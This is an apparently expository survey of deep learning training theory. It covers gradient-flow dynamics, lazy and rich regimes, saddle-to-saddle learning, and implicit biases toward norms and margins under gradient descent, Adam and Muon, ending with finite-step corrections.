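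Without an aligned start, several modes may share a direction in the hidden layer, and they compete until they separate. *From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact solution that doesn't need alignment. It still assumes whitened inputs, and it requires as many hidden units as there are inputs or outputs, whichever is fewer. It also assumes that $W_2^\top W_2 - W_1W_1^\top$ starts as a multiple $\delta$ of the identity matrix. Gradient flow conserves this matrix, so $\delta$ stays constant and the training equations become a matrix Riccati equation, a quadratic type with a known solution. In very wide networks, a standard way of choosing starting weights approximately satisfies this starting condition.

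More layers change the timing. With $L$ layers of equal weights, the equation is

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = L\,z^{2-2/L}(s - z).$$

With three layers and a starting strength $z_0$ of 0.001, the two modes reach half strength at times of about 3.1 and 9.1. The wait now grows as a power of $1/z_0$ instead of its logarithm, so making $z_0$ a thousand times smaller makes the wait roughly ten times longer.

All of this assumes gradient flow. Under Adam, which does not conserve $\delta$, nothing justifies replacing $a^2 + b^2$ by a function of $z$.

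### Lazy and rich training

When $|\delta|$ is much larger than $s$, the factor $\sqrt{\delta^2+4z^2}$ hardly changes during training. The equation is then close to $dz/dt = |\delta|(s-z)$. Every mode approaches its target exponentially at the same rate, without a plateau, so no mode is learned before another. With $\delta = 10$ and a start near zero, the modes of strength 3 and 1 both reach half strength at about $t = 0.07$.

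The factor $a^2 + b^2$ is a simple case of the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a gradient step on one example changes the output on another. When $\delta = 10$, training for the mode of strength 3 is lazy, because the factor rises only from 10 to 11.7 and the larger weight changes by only 4 per cent. Training from the balanced start is rich, with the factor rising from 0.002 to 6 and both weights growing more than fiftyfold.

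The difference can decide whether a network learns at all. Suppose a balanced two-weight network has learned $f(x) = 2x$ and the data change to $y = -2x$. The product $z$ then obeys $dz/dt = -2z(2+z)$, so it falls towards zero but never crosses it. If $\delta$ is 0.1 instead, $z$ passes through zero at a speed of 0.2 and goes on to $-2$. Dominé and colleagues prove a more general version of this result and add that rounding errors let balanced networks escape from zero in simulations, but only after a very long delay.

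So far only the size of $\delta$ has mattered. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, show that its sign matters too once a hidden unit has several inputs. Let $f(x) = b\,w\cdot x$, write $\beta = bw$ for the function's coefficients and $\beta_*$ for their target, and let $\delta = b^2 - \|w\|^2$. With whitened inputs,

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} = (b^2 I + ww^\top)(\beta_* - \beta).$$

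If $\delta$ is large and positive, the first term dominates and $\beta$ moves straight towards the target, which is lazy training. If $\delta$ is large and negative, $\beta$ can at first move only along $w$. The network quickly finds the best fit in that direction, and then $w$ slowly turns towards the target. Kunin and colleagues call this delayed rich training. For example, let $\delta = -100$, let $\beta_*$ have length one, and let $w$ start at 60 degrees to it. The quick phase takes a few hundredths of a unit of time and reduces the loss to three quarters of its value at $\beta = 0$. It then takes about 127 more units for $w$ to turn to within 26 degrees of the target.

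For linear networks with several outputs, the behavior also depends on how the number of inputs compares with the number of outputs. In Dominé and colleagues' solution, networks with more inputs than outputs behave like this single unit. Those with more outputs than inputs do the reverse, and those with equal numbers become lazy for either sign.

A ReLU between the layers changes the effect of a positive $\delta$. When $\delta$ is positive, the incoming weights are small compared with the outgoing ones, so a small absolute change can turn them through a large angle. In a linear network this has little effect on the kernel, because $b^2I$ dominates it. In a ReLU network, the direction of $w$ determines which examples activate the unit, so turning it changes the features. When Kunin and colleagues trained a wide ReLU network on data generated by a narrow one, small starting weights with a large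 positive $\delta$ gave the lowest test error. The same $\delta$ can therefore go with lazy training in a linear network and rich training in a ReLU network. The conservation law fixes the relative sizes of the layers, but whether those sizes make training rich or lazy depends on the architecture.

Imbalance can also affect what a network does later. Dominé and colleagues trained linear networks on a hierarchy of living things, then taught them a new property of one item while keeping the other weights fixed. After the first task, the networks all computed the same function, whatever their $\delta$. But balanced networks and those with a positive $\delta$ extended the new property to related items, while those with a clearly negative $\delta$ did not. Conservation therefore does better on the fourth test here than in the two-weight network, although only after a second round of training.

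### From saddle to saddle

The weights are near a saddle on each plateau of the two-mode example. The saddles are at strengths $(0,0)$, $(3,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the global minimum is at $(3,1)$. From a small balanced start, training stays near $(0,0)$, then near $(3,0)$, and then goes to the minimum. It never comes near $(0,1)$, because the strong mode grows first.

Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, conjecture that this happens in deep linear networks generally, without an aligned or balanced start. In the limit of vanishingly small random starting weights, gradient flow should pass close to a series of saddles, each corresponding to a matrix of higher rank (more active modes) than the last. They also show that if the starting weights have variance $w^{-\gamma}$ in a network of large width $w$, training starts close to a saddle and far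 from any minimum when $\gamma > 1$. When $\gamma < 1$, it starts very close to a global minimum and far from any saddle, so training is lazy.

Jacot and colleagues use symmetry to find sets of weights that training cannot leave. Adding hidden units whose weights are all zero makes a narrow linear network wider without changing its function. Gradient flow keeps those weights at zero, so the wide network can follow the same path as the narrow one, or a version of that path with rotated hidden layers. They prove that, when training starts from very small weights, the network escapes the first saddle along the path of a network one unit wide, up to such a rotation. The proof covers a wide range of convex losses but requires the gradient at zero to have a single strongest mode. The result holds with probability one for networks with up to three weight matrices. For deeper networks they could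 guarantee only a probability of one half, because they couldn't rule out training getting stuck near the origin.

The later steps remain a conjecture because the path might approach the next saddle from an unfavourable direction. In one experiment, a network with four weight matrices and hidden layers of 100 units learned to fill in a $10\times10$ matrix of rank 3, and its loss showed three plateaus. The symmetry argument works from almost any small initial weights, but it is clearly less precise than the exact solution and fully explains only one step.

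Nonlinear networks are even harder to analyse. When a two-layer ReLU network starts from very small balanced weights, its output stays near zero while the hidden units turn towards directions determined by the data, before they grow and fit the data. Kunin and colleagues point out that earlier researchers could calculate these directions only for special datasets, such as those with orthogonal inputs. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) extends the analysis of the first escape to deeper ReLU networks.

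### Plateaus from interchangeable units

Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Quadratic Forms*, look for a common description of early learning across architectures. They start from the swap symmetry of hidden units, which the attention heads or experts in a layer also have. Let $w_i$ hold all the weights of unit $i$. Near zero weights, a smooth function is approximately a constant plus linear and quadratic terms. Ziyin and colleagues also assume that the gradient for a unit's weights is zero whenever that unit's own weights are zero. This removes the linear terms, along with all products between different units. The swap symmetry makes the remaining terms the same for every unit, which gives

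$$f(x) \approx f_0(x) + \sum_i w_i^\top A(x)\,w_i .$$

Only the matrix $A(x)$ depends on the architecture. For a tanh unit with incoming weights $u$ and outgoing weight $v$, the approximation is $v\tanh(u\cdot x) \approx v\,u\cdot x$. A two-layer tanh network therefore behaves like a linear network at the start of training, which helps to explain why Saxe and colleagues' formula fit their tanh network.

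Symmetry matters less to this result than the paper's framing suggests, because in all its main examples the output is a sum of identical functions, one for each unit, and expanding such a sum gives the quadratic form directly. The expansion also leaves out an important part of attention. At this order a head averages over all positions, because the query and key matrices, which determine where it attends, first appear in fourth-order terms.

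The approximation still makes training much simpler. Gradient descent on the quadratic form depends on the weights only through the matrix $\sum_i w_iw_i^\top$, whose size does not grow with the number of units. If the matrices $A(x)$ for all training examples also share the same eigenvectors, the strengths $z_k$ along those eigenvectors obey

$$\frac{dz_k}{dt} = z_k\Big(r_k - \sum_j C_{kj}z_j\Big).$$

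This is the Lotka–Volterra equation, which ecologists use to model competing species. The data determine the growth rates $r_k$ and the competition terms $C_{kj}$. Without competition between different modes, each mode follows the logistic curve of the linear network and switches on at about time $\ln(1/z_0)/r_k$. Requiring shared eigenvectors is a severe restriction, because in an ordinary two-layer network the matrices for two examples share eigenvectors only if the inputs are parallel. However, Ziyin and colleagues also give a more general solution that includes Saxe and colleagues' linear networks.

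Many small drops can add up to a smooth curve. Measure time in units of $\ln(1/z_0)$, and suppose that mode $k$ has growth rate $k^{-p}$ and contributes $k^{-q}$ to the loss, with $q > 1$. By time $T$ the network has learned roughly the first $T^{1/p}$ modes. The rest add up to a loss proportional to

$$T^{-(q-1)/p}.$$

With $p = 1$ and $q = 2$, doubling the training time halves the loss. The same equation can therefore produce both plateaus and power laws, depending only on how many modes there are and how closely their switching times follow one another. This power law describes loss over time within one run and does not cover the better-known scaling laws for model size and amount of data.

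Ziyin and colleagues tested the quadratic form on a two-layer perceptron, a convolutional network and two kinds of attention layer. With a starting scale of 0.01, it followed the original networks almost exactly, even under Adam, which the theory does not cover, but at 0.2 it visibly failed. The labels in this test also came from a quadratic form, which favours the theory. Some plateaus in their experiments do not fit the theory, which they attribute to higher-order terms. ReLU units, biases and normalisation layers violate the theory's assumptions and need separate treatment.

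The evidence for the power law is narrower. The loss curve had the predicted slope in a network with built-in Fourier features, which was designed so that its growth rates and contributions fall off as powers of $k$. The loss of a standard tanh network trained on the raw input did not follow a power law. In the theory, the exponent comes from the spectrum of the data and architecture, but Ziyin and colleagues leave open whether realistic data and architectures produce a spectrum that gives a power law.

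## Which solution training reaches: margins and norms

Researchers can solve the equations of training only for linear networks and a few other special cases, so many look for a rule that predicts where training ends rather than the path it takes. Weight settings that fit the training examples may give very different outputs on other inputs, and a training method's tendency to reach some of these settings rather than others is called its implicit bias. The simplest description of this bias would be a function $R(\theta)$, known in advance, such that training always ends at the zero-loss setting with the smallest $R$. One could then find the end point by solving an ordinary optimisation problem, without tracking how the weights changed during training.

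### Least squares from zero

Linear regression has such a function. Let $f(x) = w\cdot x$, with fewer examples than weights, and train on the squared error from $w = 0$. Writing $e_n = y_n - w\cdot x_n$ for the error on example $n$, the gradient of half the summed squared error is

$$\nabla L = -\sum_n e_n x_n ,$$

so each step adds some multiple of each training input to $w$. Since $w$ starts at zero, it is always a combination of the training inputs. Suppose that it reaches zero loss at $w_\infty$, and let $w'$ be any other solution with zero loss. Both give the same output on every training input, so $(w' - w_\infty)\cdot x_n = 0$ for all $n$. The difference is perpendicular to every input and therefore to $w_\infty$ itself, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

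$$\|w'\|^2 = \|w_\infty\|^2 + \|w' - w_\infty\|^2 .$$

Training therefore reaches the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights). For example, suppose there is only one training example, with $x = (1, 2)$ and $y = 5$. The weights $(5, 0)$, $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$ all fit it, as do infinitely many others. Gradient descent can only reach a multiple of the input, so it ends at $(1, 2)$.

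This principle passes all four tests. The proof never solves the dynamics, and it eliminates every solution but one. It doesn't need infinitely small steps, and Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) note in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that momentum and random batches don't change the result either. In a linear model the weights determine the function, so the principle also has consequences for new inputs. For instance, the trained model outputs zero on any input perpendicular to all the training inputs.

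If training starts elsewhere, it ends at the solution nearest to the start, because the part of $w$ perpendicular to the inputs never changes. One can find this part without following a trajectory, but its constancy is not a conservation law in the earlier sense, because the part depends on the dataset. *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* (Vardi and Shamir, 2020) shows that the same argument works for a single neuron $\sigma(w\cdot x)$ if $\sigma$ is strictly increasing, because fitting an example then requires one particular value of $w\cdot x$, as in the linear case.

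### Margins

Classification needs a different principle, because the usual losses have no minimum. Let the labels be $+1$ and $-1$, and multiply each input by its label, so that a linear classifier is correct on example $n$ when $w\cdot x_n > 0$. With the exponential loss $\sum_n e^{-w\cdot x_n}$, once every example is classified correctly, making $w$ longer always lowers the loss, so the weights grow forever. But only their direction affects the classifier's decisions, so we can ask which direction they approach.

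The margin of a direction is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example,

$$\min_n \frac{w\cdot x_n}{\|w\|} .$$

Maximising it is equivalent to finding the shortest vector $\hat w$ with $\hat w\cdot x_n \ge 1$ for every example. This is the problem that a support vector machine solves, a classifier that long predates the current interest in deep networks. Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent solves it too, although nothing in the loss mentions a margin. If a linear classifier can separate the data, the loss is smooth with an exponential tail and the learning rate is small enough, then

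$$w(t) = \hat w\ln t + \rho(t),$$

where $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The starting point does not matter, unlike in least squares, because the growing weights eventually swamp it.

In the proof, each example contributes $e^{-w\cdot x_n}x_n$ to the movement of $w$. As $w$ grows, the examples with the smallest $w\cdot x_n$ come to dominate this sum exponentially, so $w$ approaches a nonnegative combination of the examples nearest to the boundary. This is also the condition that identifies the maximum margin. Losses whose tails fall only as a power law do not give the nearest examples this dominance, and a follow-up paper showed that gradient descent on such losses doesn't reach the maximum margin.

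Two examples, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, are enough to show how slow the convergence is. The shortest vector that meets both constraints is $\hat w = (1, \tfrac12)$, so the ratio $w_2/w_1$ should approach a half. Gradient flow from zero gives $\dot w_1 = e^{-w_1}$ and $\dot w_2 = 2e^{-2w_2}$, with the solutions

$$w_1 = \ln(1+t), \qquad w_2 = \tfrac12\ln(1+4t).$$

The ratio starts at 2 and falls to 0.65 by time 100, when the loss is about 0.012. By time one million, the loss is ten thousand times smaller, but the ratio is still 0.55. It reaches 0.51 only at a time of about $10^{30}$. In general, the loss falls like $1/t$, while the error in the direction falls only like $1/\ln t$.

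Soudry and colleagues used this to explain why a network may go on improving after it has classified every training example correctly. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the error on held-out images fell from 12.4 to 8.9 per cent, while the loss on the same images rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The theory accounts for the rising loss, since the classifier also becomes more confident in its mistakes as the weights grow. The experiment is weaker evidence for an improving margin, because most of the gain came by epoch 400, when the error was 9.1 per cent and the network still got a few training images wrong. The held-out error barely moved once the training error had reached zero, by epoch 2,000. A wide margin is also only one proposed reason why trained networks do well on new data. A competing explanation is the volume of parameter space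 that good solutions occupy.

### From linear models to networks

Many networks have a scaling property that allows a similar argument. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by $\alpha > 0$ multiplies its output by $\alpha^L$ for some fixed $L$. A ReLU network without biases is homogeneous, with $L$ equal to its number of layers. Lyu and Li extended the margin result to this class in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019). The relevant problem is now

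$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_n f(\theta; x_n) \ge 1 \text{ for all } n .$$

Once a network trained by gradient flow classifies every example correctly with a small enough loss, the direction of its weights converges to that of a point satisfying the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for this problem. Roughly, this means that no small change to the weights at that point reduces their norm to first order while still meeting the constraints to first order.

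This result is somewhat weaker than the title suggests. In a convex problem, such as the one for linear classifiers, the KKT conditions guarantee a global optimum. A network's constraints are not convex, so the conditions are necessary but not sufficient. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) compares the result to a proof that an optimiser has found a point with zero gradient, which might be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle. It then shows that the difference between satisfying the conditions and being optimal matters even in a network with only two hidden ReLU units, $f(x) = v_1\sigma(w_1\cdot x) + v_2\sigma(w_2\cdot x)$.

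Their dataset has two inputs, $(1, \tfrac14)$ and $(-1, \tfrac14)$, both with the label $+1$. Suppose the first unit starts active on both inputs, with $v_1 > 0$, and the second starts inactive on both. The second unit then has no gradient and never changes, while the first unit's weights grow without limit. After rescaling, the weights approach $w_1 = (0, 2)$ and $v_1 = 2$, with the second unit at zero. At this limit, both outputs are 1 and the squared norm is 8. A network that used one unit for each input could produce the same outputs with a squared norm of 3.9.

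The end point is not even a local optimum. If we keep $v_1 = 2$ and change $w_1$ to $(p, 2 - 4p)$ for some small $p$, the first unit's output is still 1 on the first input but falls to $1 - 4p$ on the second, and its squared norm falls by about $16p$. The second unit can supply the missing $4p$ with an increase of only $7.8p$ in its own squared norm. The end point satisfies the KKT conditions despite this possible improvement because the second unit's output is the product of two weights that are both zero, so changing either of them has no effect to first order.

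Vardi and colleagues say only that this happens with constant probability under ordinary random initialisation. If the weights come from a rotationally symmetric distribution, the probability, calculated from the angles between the inputs, is about 0.6 per cent. The gap between the two norms can be arbitrarily large, though, if the inputs point in nearly opposite directions. Most of the paper's other counterexamples depend on specially chosen starting weights.

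The paper also shows that in fully connected linear networks of any depth, gradient flow reaches a global optimum of the margin problem. In a two-layer ReLU network without shared weights, it reaches at least a local optimum if every hidden unit has a nonzero input on every training example. For linear networks in general, each layer is optimal given the others, so improving the solution would require changing more than one layer at once.

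Even where training does minimise the norm of the weights, it takes another step to learn something about the function. That step depends on the architecture. In a diagonal linear network,

$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i b_i x_i ,$$

each input has its own pair of weights and the function has coefficients $\beta_i = a_ib_i$. The cheapest way to produce $\beta_i$ is to make both weights the same size, which costs $a_i^2 + b_i^2 = 2|\beta_i|$. Minimising the Euclidean norm of the weights therefore minimises $\sum_i|\beta_i|$, the $\ell_1$ norm of the function's coefficients, and this tends to set many of them to zero. In a fully connected linear network, the same principle minimises the Euclidean norm of the coefficients instead. For nonlinear networks the margin problem is usually too hard to solve, although researchers have solved it for networks that learn modular addition.

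### Other optimisers, other norms

The step of a given size that lowers the loss fastest depends on how one measures size. Gradient descent takes that step if size means Euclidean length. Sign descent takes it if size means the $\ell_\infty$ norm (the largest absolute entry of the step), and Muon takes it if size means the spectral norm (the largest singular value of the update to a weight matrix).

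Changing how we measure length changes which solution training reaches. On the single example $(1, 2)$, gradient descent from zero moves along $(1, 2)$, while sign descent moves along $(1, 1)$. If we scale both vectors to Euclidean length one, $(1, 2)$ has the larger margin. If we instead scale them so that their largest entry is one, $(1, 1)$ has the larger margin, with an output of 3 compared with 2.5 for $(\tfrac12, 1)$.

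Gronich and Vardi (2026) prove a general version in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*. Adam converges in direction to a KKT point of the margin problem with the $\ell_\infty$ norm instead of the Euclidean norm. For Muon, the norm is the largest spectral norm among the network's weight matrices. Engineers often use Muon for the matrices and Adam for everything else. The relevant norm is then the larger of the two, with the spectral norm multiplied by the ratio of Adam's learning rate to Muon's, so learning rates chosen for speed also affect how the margin is defined.

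The proof is difficult because momentum mixes old gradients with new ones. Gronich and Vardi require the learning rate to decay quickly enough that the gradient changes little over momentum's averaging window, but slowly enough that the weights can still travel any distance. Momentum then matches the current gradient more and more closely in every entry large enough to matter. Adam divides momentum by the root of the average squared gradient, which leaves approximately the sign of each of these entries. Adam breaks the conservation laws of gradient flow, but it has its own principle describing where training ends.

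The theorem requires the network to be smooth as well as homogeneous, which excludes ordinary ReLU units but allows squared ones. Gronich and Vardi also assume that the weights' direction converges with a positive margin, which earlier researchers proved for gradient descent. They leave out Adam's small stability constant, and this matters because the gradients eventually become smaller than any constant as the loss goes to zero. Earlier researchers who kept the constant found that a version of Adam maximises the Euclidean margin, as gradient descent does. Gronich and Vardi reasonably argue that real training stops long before the gradients become that small, but for the same reason a limit at infinite time may have little to do with a finite run.

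Their experiments trained two-layer networks to classify 2,048 handwritten digits as even or odd, until the loss reached $10^{-8}$. Averaged over ten random starts, each method did best on the margin the theory assigns to it. Muon had the largest spectral margin and gradient descent the largest Euclidean one. Sign descent with momentum had a larger $\ell_\infty$ margin than Adam, as expected if Adam's bias comes from its resemblance to sign descent. ReLU networks behaved similarly, although the theorem does not cover them.

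These results don't show which margin leads to better performance on new data, and Gronich and Vardi leave that question open. The results also don't apply directly to large language models, even though engineers train those with Adam and Muon. A language model's loss never approaches zero, because the same opening words can have many continuations, and training usually includes weight decay, which stops the weights from growing forever. The closest result that Gronich and Vardi cite is by Xie and Li (2024), who studied AdamW, a variant of Adam with weight decay. They showed that if AdamW converges, the solution it reaches satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising the loss subject to a limit on the largest weight.

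### The scale of the starting weights

With the squared error the weights settle at finite values, so traces of the start remain. The diagonal linear network shows what they can do. Let every pair start at $a_i = c$ and $b_i = 0$, so that the network initially outputs zero. Under gradient flow, each pair obeys the equations of the two-weight network with a different driving term,

$$\dot a_i = b_i\sum_n e_nx_{n,i}, \qquad \dot b_i = a_i\sum_n e_nx_{n,i},$$

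where $x_{n,i}$ is the $i$-th entry of input $n$. If $E_n$ is the error on example $n$ accumulated over time and $\phi_i = \sum_n E_nx_{n,i}$, the solution is $a_i = c\cosh\phi_i$ and $b_i = c\sinh\phi_i$. Their product is $\beta_i = \tfrac12c^2\sinh 2\phi_i$, and therefore

$$\operatorname{arcsinh}\frac{2\beta_i}{c^2} = 2\sum_n E_n x_{n,i} .$$

In linear regression, $w$ itself was a combination of the inputs. Here a curved version of $\beta$ is. The left side is the slope of the convex function

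$$R_c(\beta) = \sum_i\int_0^{\beta_i}\operatorname{arcsinh}\frac{2u}{c^2}\,du ,$$

and the slope is perpendicular to the difference between any two solutions, so $R_c$ is smallest at the solution that training reaches. When $c$ is large, the arcsinh is almost a straight line and $R_c$ is proportional to the squared Euclidean norm. When $c$ is very small, the arcsinh has nearly the same large value for all coefficients that are not close to zero, and $R_c$ behaves like the $\ell_1$ norm. Vardi and Shamir credit Woodworth and colleagues (2020) with finding the function for diagonal networks and showing how it moves between the two norms.

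For the example $x = (1, 2)$ and $y = 5$, the end points are as follows.

| Starting scale $c$ | $\beta_1$ | $\beta_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 2.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 2.46 |

The first row is the minimum-norm solution of linear regression. As $c$ shrinks, the solution approaches $(0, 2.5)$, which ignores the first input. The difference $a_i^2 - b_i^2$ equals $c^2$ throughout training. This conserved quantity determines which function the network learns when there are two inputs and one example, whereas in the two-weight network it affected only the speed of learning and the choice between equivalent pairs of weights. Large $c$ corresponds to lazy training and small $c$ to rich training.

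### The matrix-factorisation dispute

One might hope for the same result when the weights form full matrices. The standard test is matrix completion, the task of filling in a table's missing entries from the known ones. If we write the table as a product $W = W_2W_1$ and train both factors on the known entries, we have a two-layer linear network. The smallest total of squared weights that can produce a given $W$ is twice its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. This is the counterpart of $2\sum_i|\beta_i|$. Matrices with a small nuclear norm tend to have low rank.

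Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) found that gradient descent with small steps and a small start usually produced matrices of low rank, even when the factors were large enough to allow any rank. They conjectured that it converges to the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. Other researchers later proved this in special cases. Arora and colleagues (2019) then trained products of three or more matrices and found that the deeper products recovered low-rank matrices more accurately. They proposed the opposite conjecture, that no norm can describe the bias at any depth. Razin and Cohen (2020) settled the matter in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, with a matrix that has only one missing entry:

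$$W = \begin{pmatrix} ? & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the missing entry is $q$, the determinant is $-1$ for every $q$, so the singular values multiply to 1. They differ by $|q|$, so their sum, the nuclear norm, is $\sqrt{q^2 + 4}$, which is smallest at $q = 0$. Every solution has rank 2, but as $|q|$ grows, the smaller singular value shrinks towards zero and the matrix gets closer to having rank 1. Razin and Cohen measure this with the effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values normalized to sum to 1. It is 2 at $q = 0$ and 1.06 at $q = 10$. Lowering the effective rank therefore increases the nuclear norm.

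Which way does training go? During training all four entries $W_{ij}$ of the product vary. If the layers start balanced, gradient flow can't change the sign of the determinant, for the same reason that the balanced two-weight network could not get from $2x$ to $-2x$. Suppose that the determinant starts positive. Then at all times

$$W_{11}W_{22} > W_{12}W_{21} .$$

Fitting the data brings the right side towards 1 and $W_{22}$ towards 0, so $W_{11}$ has to grow without bound. At a loss of $10^{-4}$, $W_{22}$ is at most 0.014 and the size of $W_{11}$ is at least 68. Every norm of a matrix grows at least in proportion to its largest entry and therefore goes to infinity, as does every quasi-norm, which satisfies a weaker form of the triangle inequality. Meanwhile, the effective rank falls towards 1. With the usual random starting weights, the determinant is positive with probability one half,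 however small the weights are.

The known zero makes an exact solution of rank 1 impossible, but the argument still works if that entry is 0.01. The missing entry then no longer has to grow without bound, but a positive determinant still forces it to end at 100 or more, while the solution with the smallest nuclear norm has 0.01 there. In Razin and Cohen's simulations, the missing entry did grow as the loss fell, though every run eventually left the predicted curve. The effect was stronger with three or more layers than with two.

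Razin and Cohen suggest that training minimises rank instead of a norm. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), who also refuted the nuclear-norm conjecture, gave a more specific account called greedy low-rank learning. Gradient flow from a tiny initialisation moves from saddle to saddle, fitting the data as well as possible at each rank before adding another direction. This procedure need not end at the lowest possible rank.

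Even the $2\times2$ example does not fit a simple rule of minimum rank. Let $P$ be the matrix with ones off the diagonal and zeros on it. If the product starts at a small multiple of the identity, its determinant is positive, and Razin and Cohen prove for two layers that the loss goes to zero, so the missing entry diverges. If it starts at an equally small multiple of $P$, with balanced layers, the determinant is negative. The product then stays a multiple of $P$, grows along the logistic curve and stops at $P$. Of all the solutions, $P$ has the smallest nuclear norm and the highest effective rank. Two starts that are arbitrarily close to zero, and to each other, therefore reach opposite extremes. The greedy account doesn't predict which one training reaches, because it says the strongest direction is fitted first, and here the two directions are equally strong.

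### A single ReLU neuron

Razin and Cohen ruled out norms as a description of which solution training reaches. Vardi and Shamir ruled out every function of the weights for a single ReLU neuron $\sigma(w\cdot x)$ trained with the squared error. They start at $w = 0$ and set the ReLU's slope there to one, since otherwise the weights would never move.

Their data consist of three examples:

$$x_1 = (3, -1, 0),\ y_1 = 16; \qquad x_2 = (4, 2, 0),\ y_2 = 18; \qquad x_3 = (0, \gamma, \gamma),\ y_3 = 0 .$$

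For any $\gamma \ge 0$, the weights $(5, -1, s)$ give zero loss for every $s \le 0$, because the neuron is then inactive on the third example, as its label requires. The value of $s$ that training reaches depends on $\gamma$. At first the second weight rises above zero, so the third example wrongly activates the neuron, and gradient flow lowers the third weight to correct this. Once the neuron is inactive on that example, the third weight stops changing. The correction up to that point is larger for larger $\gamma$, so the final $s$ is 0 for $\gamma = 0$, about $-0.04$ for $\gamma = 1$ and about $-0.21$ for $\gamma = 5$.

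Suppose training always minimised some function $R(w)$ among the solutions. The points with $s = 0$, $-0.04$ and $-0.21$ are solutions for all these datasets, and each is the end point for one of them, so $R$ must have the same value at all three. Rotating the inputs rotates the trajectory, and scaling the labels scales it. So $R$ must stay the same when any vector is displaced at right angles by a certain fraction of its length. Two nearby vectors of equal length can be displaced to the same point, so $R$ can depend only on length. Each displacement also makes the vector slightly longer, and by repeating it Vardi and Shamir show that $R$ is constant everywhere except possibly at zero, so minimising $R$ doesn't rule out any solutions.

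They reach a similar conclusion for a neuron that also has an outgoing weight, $v\,\sigma(w\cdot x)$. Any such function can enforce only the balance between $|v|$ and $\|w\|$ that gradient flow conserves. This second result is less certain because it assumes a property of the end points that they checked only in simulations.

The failure is exact but, in this example, very small. The weights for $\gamma = 5$ are less than 0.1 per cent longer than the shortest solution. Vardi and Shamir also prove that a ReLU neuron trained from zero never ends at a solution more than twice as long as the shortest. Let $w^*$ be any zero-loss solution. The ReLU never decreases, so $\sigma(w\cdot x_n) - \sigma(w^*\cdot x_n)$ never has the opposite sign to $w\cdot x_n - w^*\cdot x_n$, and it follows that

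$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\tfrac12\|w - w^*\|^2 = -\nabla L\cdot(w - w^*) \le 0 .$$

The weights never move further from any solution. If $w^*$ is the shortest solution, they start at distance $\|w^*\|$ from it and end no further away, so their final length is at most $2\|w^*\|$. This is still a global explanation. We can derive it from one property of the ReLU without solving the dynamics, and it limits how complicated the learned function can be, although it does not determine where the weights end up.

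### Norms or end-point principles?

The matrix example rules out norms and quasi-norms, but not other kinds of principle, such as the greedy account or a function like $R_c$ that depends on the starting point. The ReLU neuron example rules out much more. The neuron started from the same point in every run, so making $R$ depend on the starting point would not help. The data differed between runs, and any exact principle would have to take them into account.

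If $R$ can depend on the data, the triviality objection to variational principles returns. Vardi and Shamir note that one could set $R$ to zero at the weights gradient flow reaches on a given dataset and to one everywhere else. A useful $R$ would have to depend on the data more simply, and in the ReLU example it would have to capture how long one example stayed active. That duration depends on the path training takes, so it is hard to see how a formula could give it without following at least part of that path.

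The other option is to accept approximate principles. Simon and colleagues expect a useful theory of training to fail in small or handcrafted cases, and they accept this in exchange for a simple picture of realistic ones. The counterexamples here have two or three training examples and at most one missing entry, so they do not show that norms are poor guides in large networks. But a bound within a factor of two has been proved only for a single neuron, and in the matrix example the norm is wrong by an unlimited factor, while the tendency to low rank is right for half of the random starts. End-point principles remain tenable on this evidence, but outside linear models and a few special architectures they give only a tendency or a bound, and researchers still have to determine which networks and starting weights each principle holds for.

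## Large steps and the edge of stability

The learning rate $\eta$ also limits where training can end, and gradient flow does not capture this limit. A single weight $x$ with loss $\tfrac12kx^2$, where $k$ is the curvature, has gradient $kx$, so each step of gradient descent multiplies $x$ by $1-\eta k$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $k = 5$, the weight halves at every step. At $k = 20$ the factor is $-1$, and the weight jumps back and forth between two points forever. At $k = 21$ the factor is $-1.1$, so after 50 steps the weight is 117 times as far from the minimum as it was at the start. By contrast, gradient flow converges for every positive $k$, and faster for larger $k$.

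The sharpness $S$ of a network's loss is its largest curvature in any direction. Near any setting of the weights, the loss is approximately quadratic, so one would expect gradient descent with step size $\eta$ to diverge wherever $S$ exceeds $2/\eta$.

### A correction for finite steps

Backward error analysis, a method from numerical mathematics, looks for a slightly different loss whose gradient flow passes through the points that gradient descent visits. Write this flow as $\dot\theta = -\nabla L - \eta F$, with $F$ still unknown, and let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Over a time $\eta$ the flow moves the weights by

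$$-\eta\nabla L - \eta^2F + \tfrac12\eta^2H\nabla L + \dots,$$

where the third term appears because the gradient changes along the way. A gradient step moves them by exactly $-\eta\nabla L$, so $F$ must equal $\tfrac12H\nabla L$. This is the gradient of $\tfrac14\|\nabla L\|^2$, and the modified loss is

$$\tilde L = L + \frac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla L\|^2 .$$

Barrett and Dherin derived this formula in *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (2021). In *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* (2026), Ziyin, Ren and colleagues interpret the extra term thermodynamically and show that it generally breaks rescaling symmetries but preserves rotations. In the two-weight network the term is $\tfrac{\eta}{4}e^2(a^2+b^2)$, which favours weights of equal size, consistent with the slow decline of $a^2 - b^2$ under finite steps.

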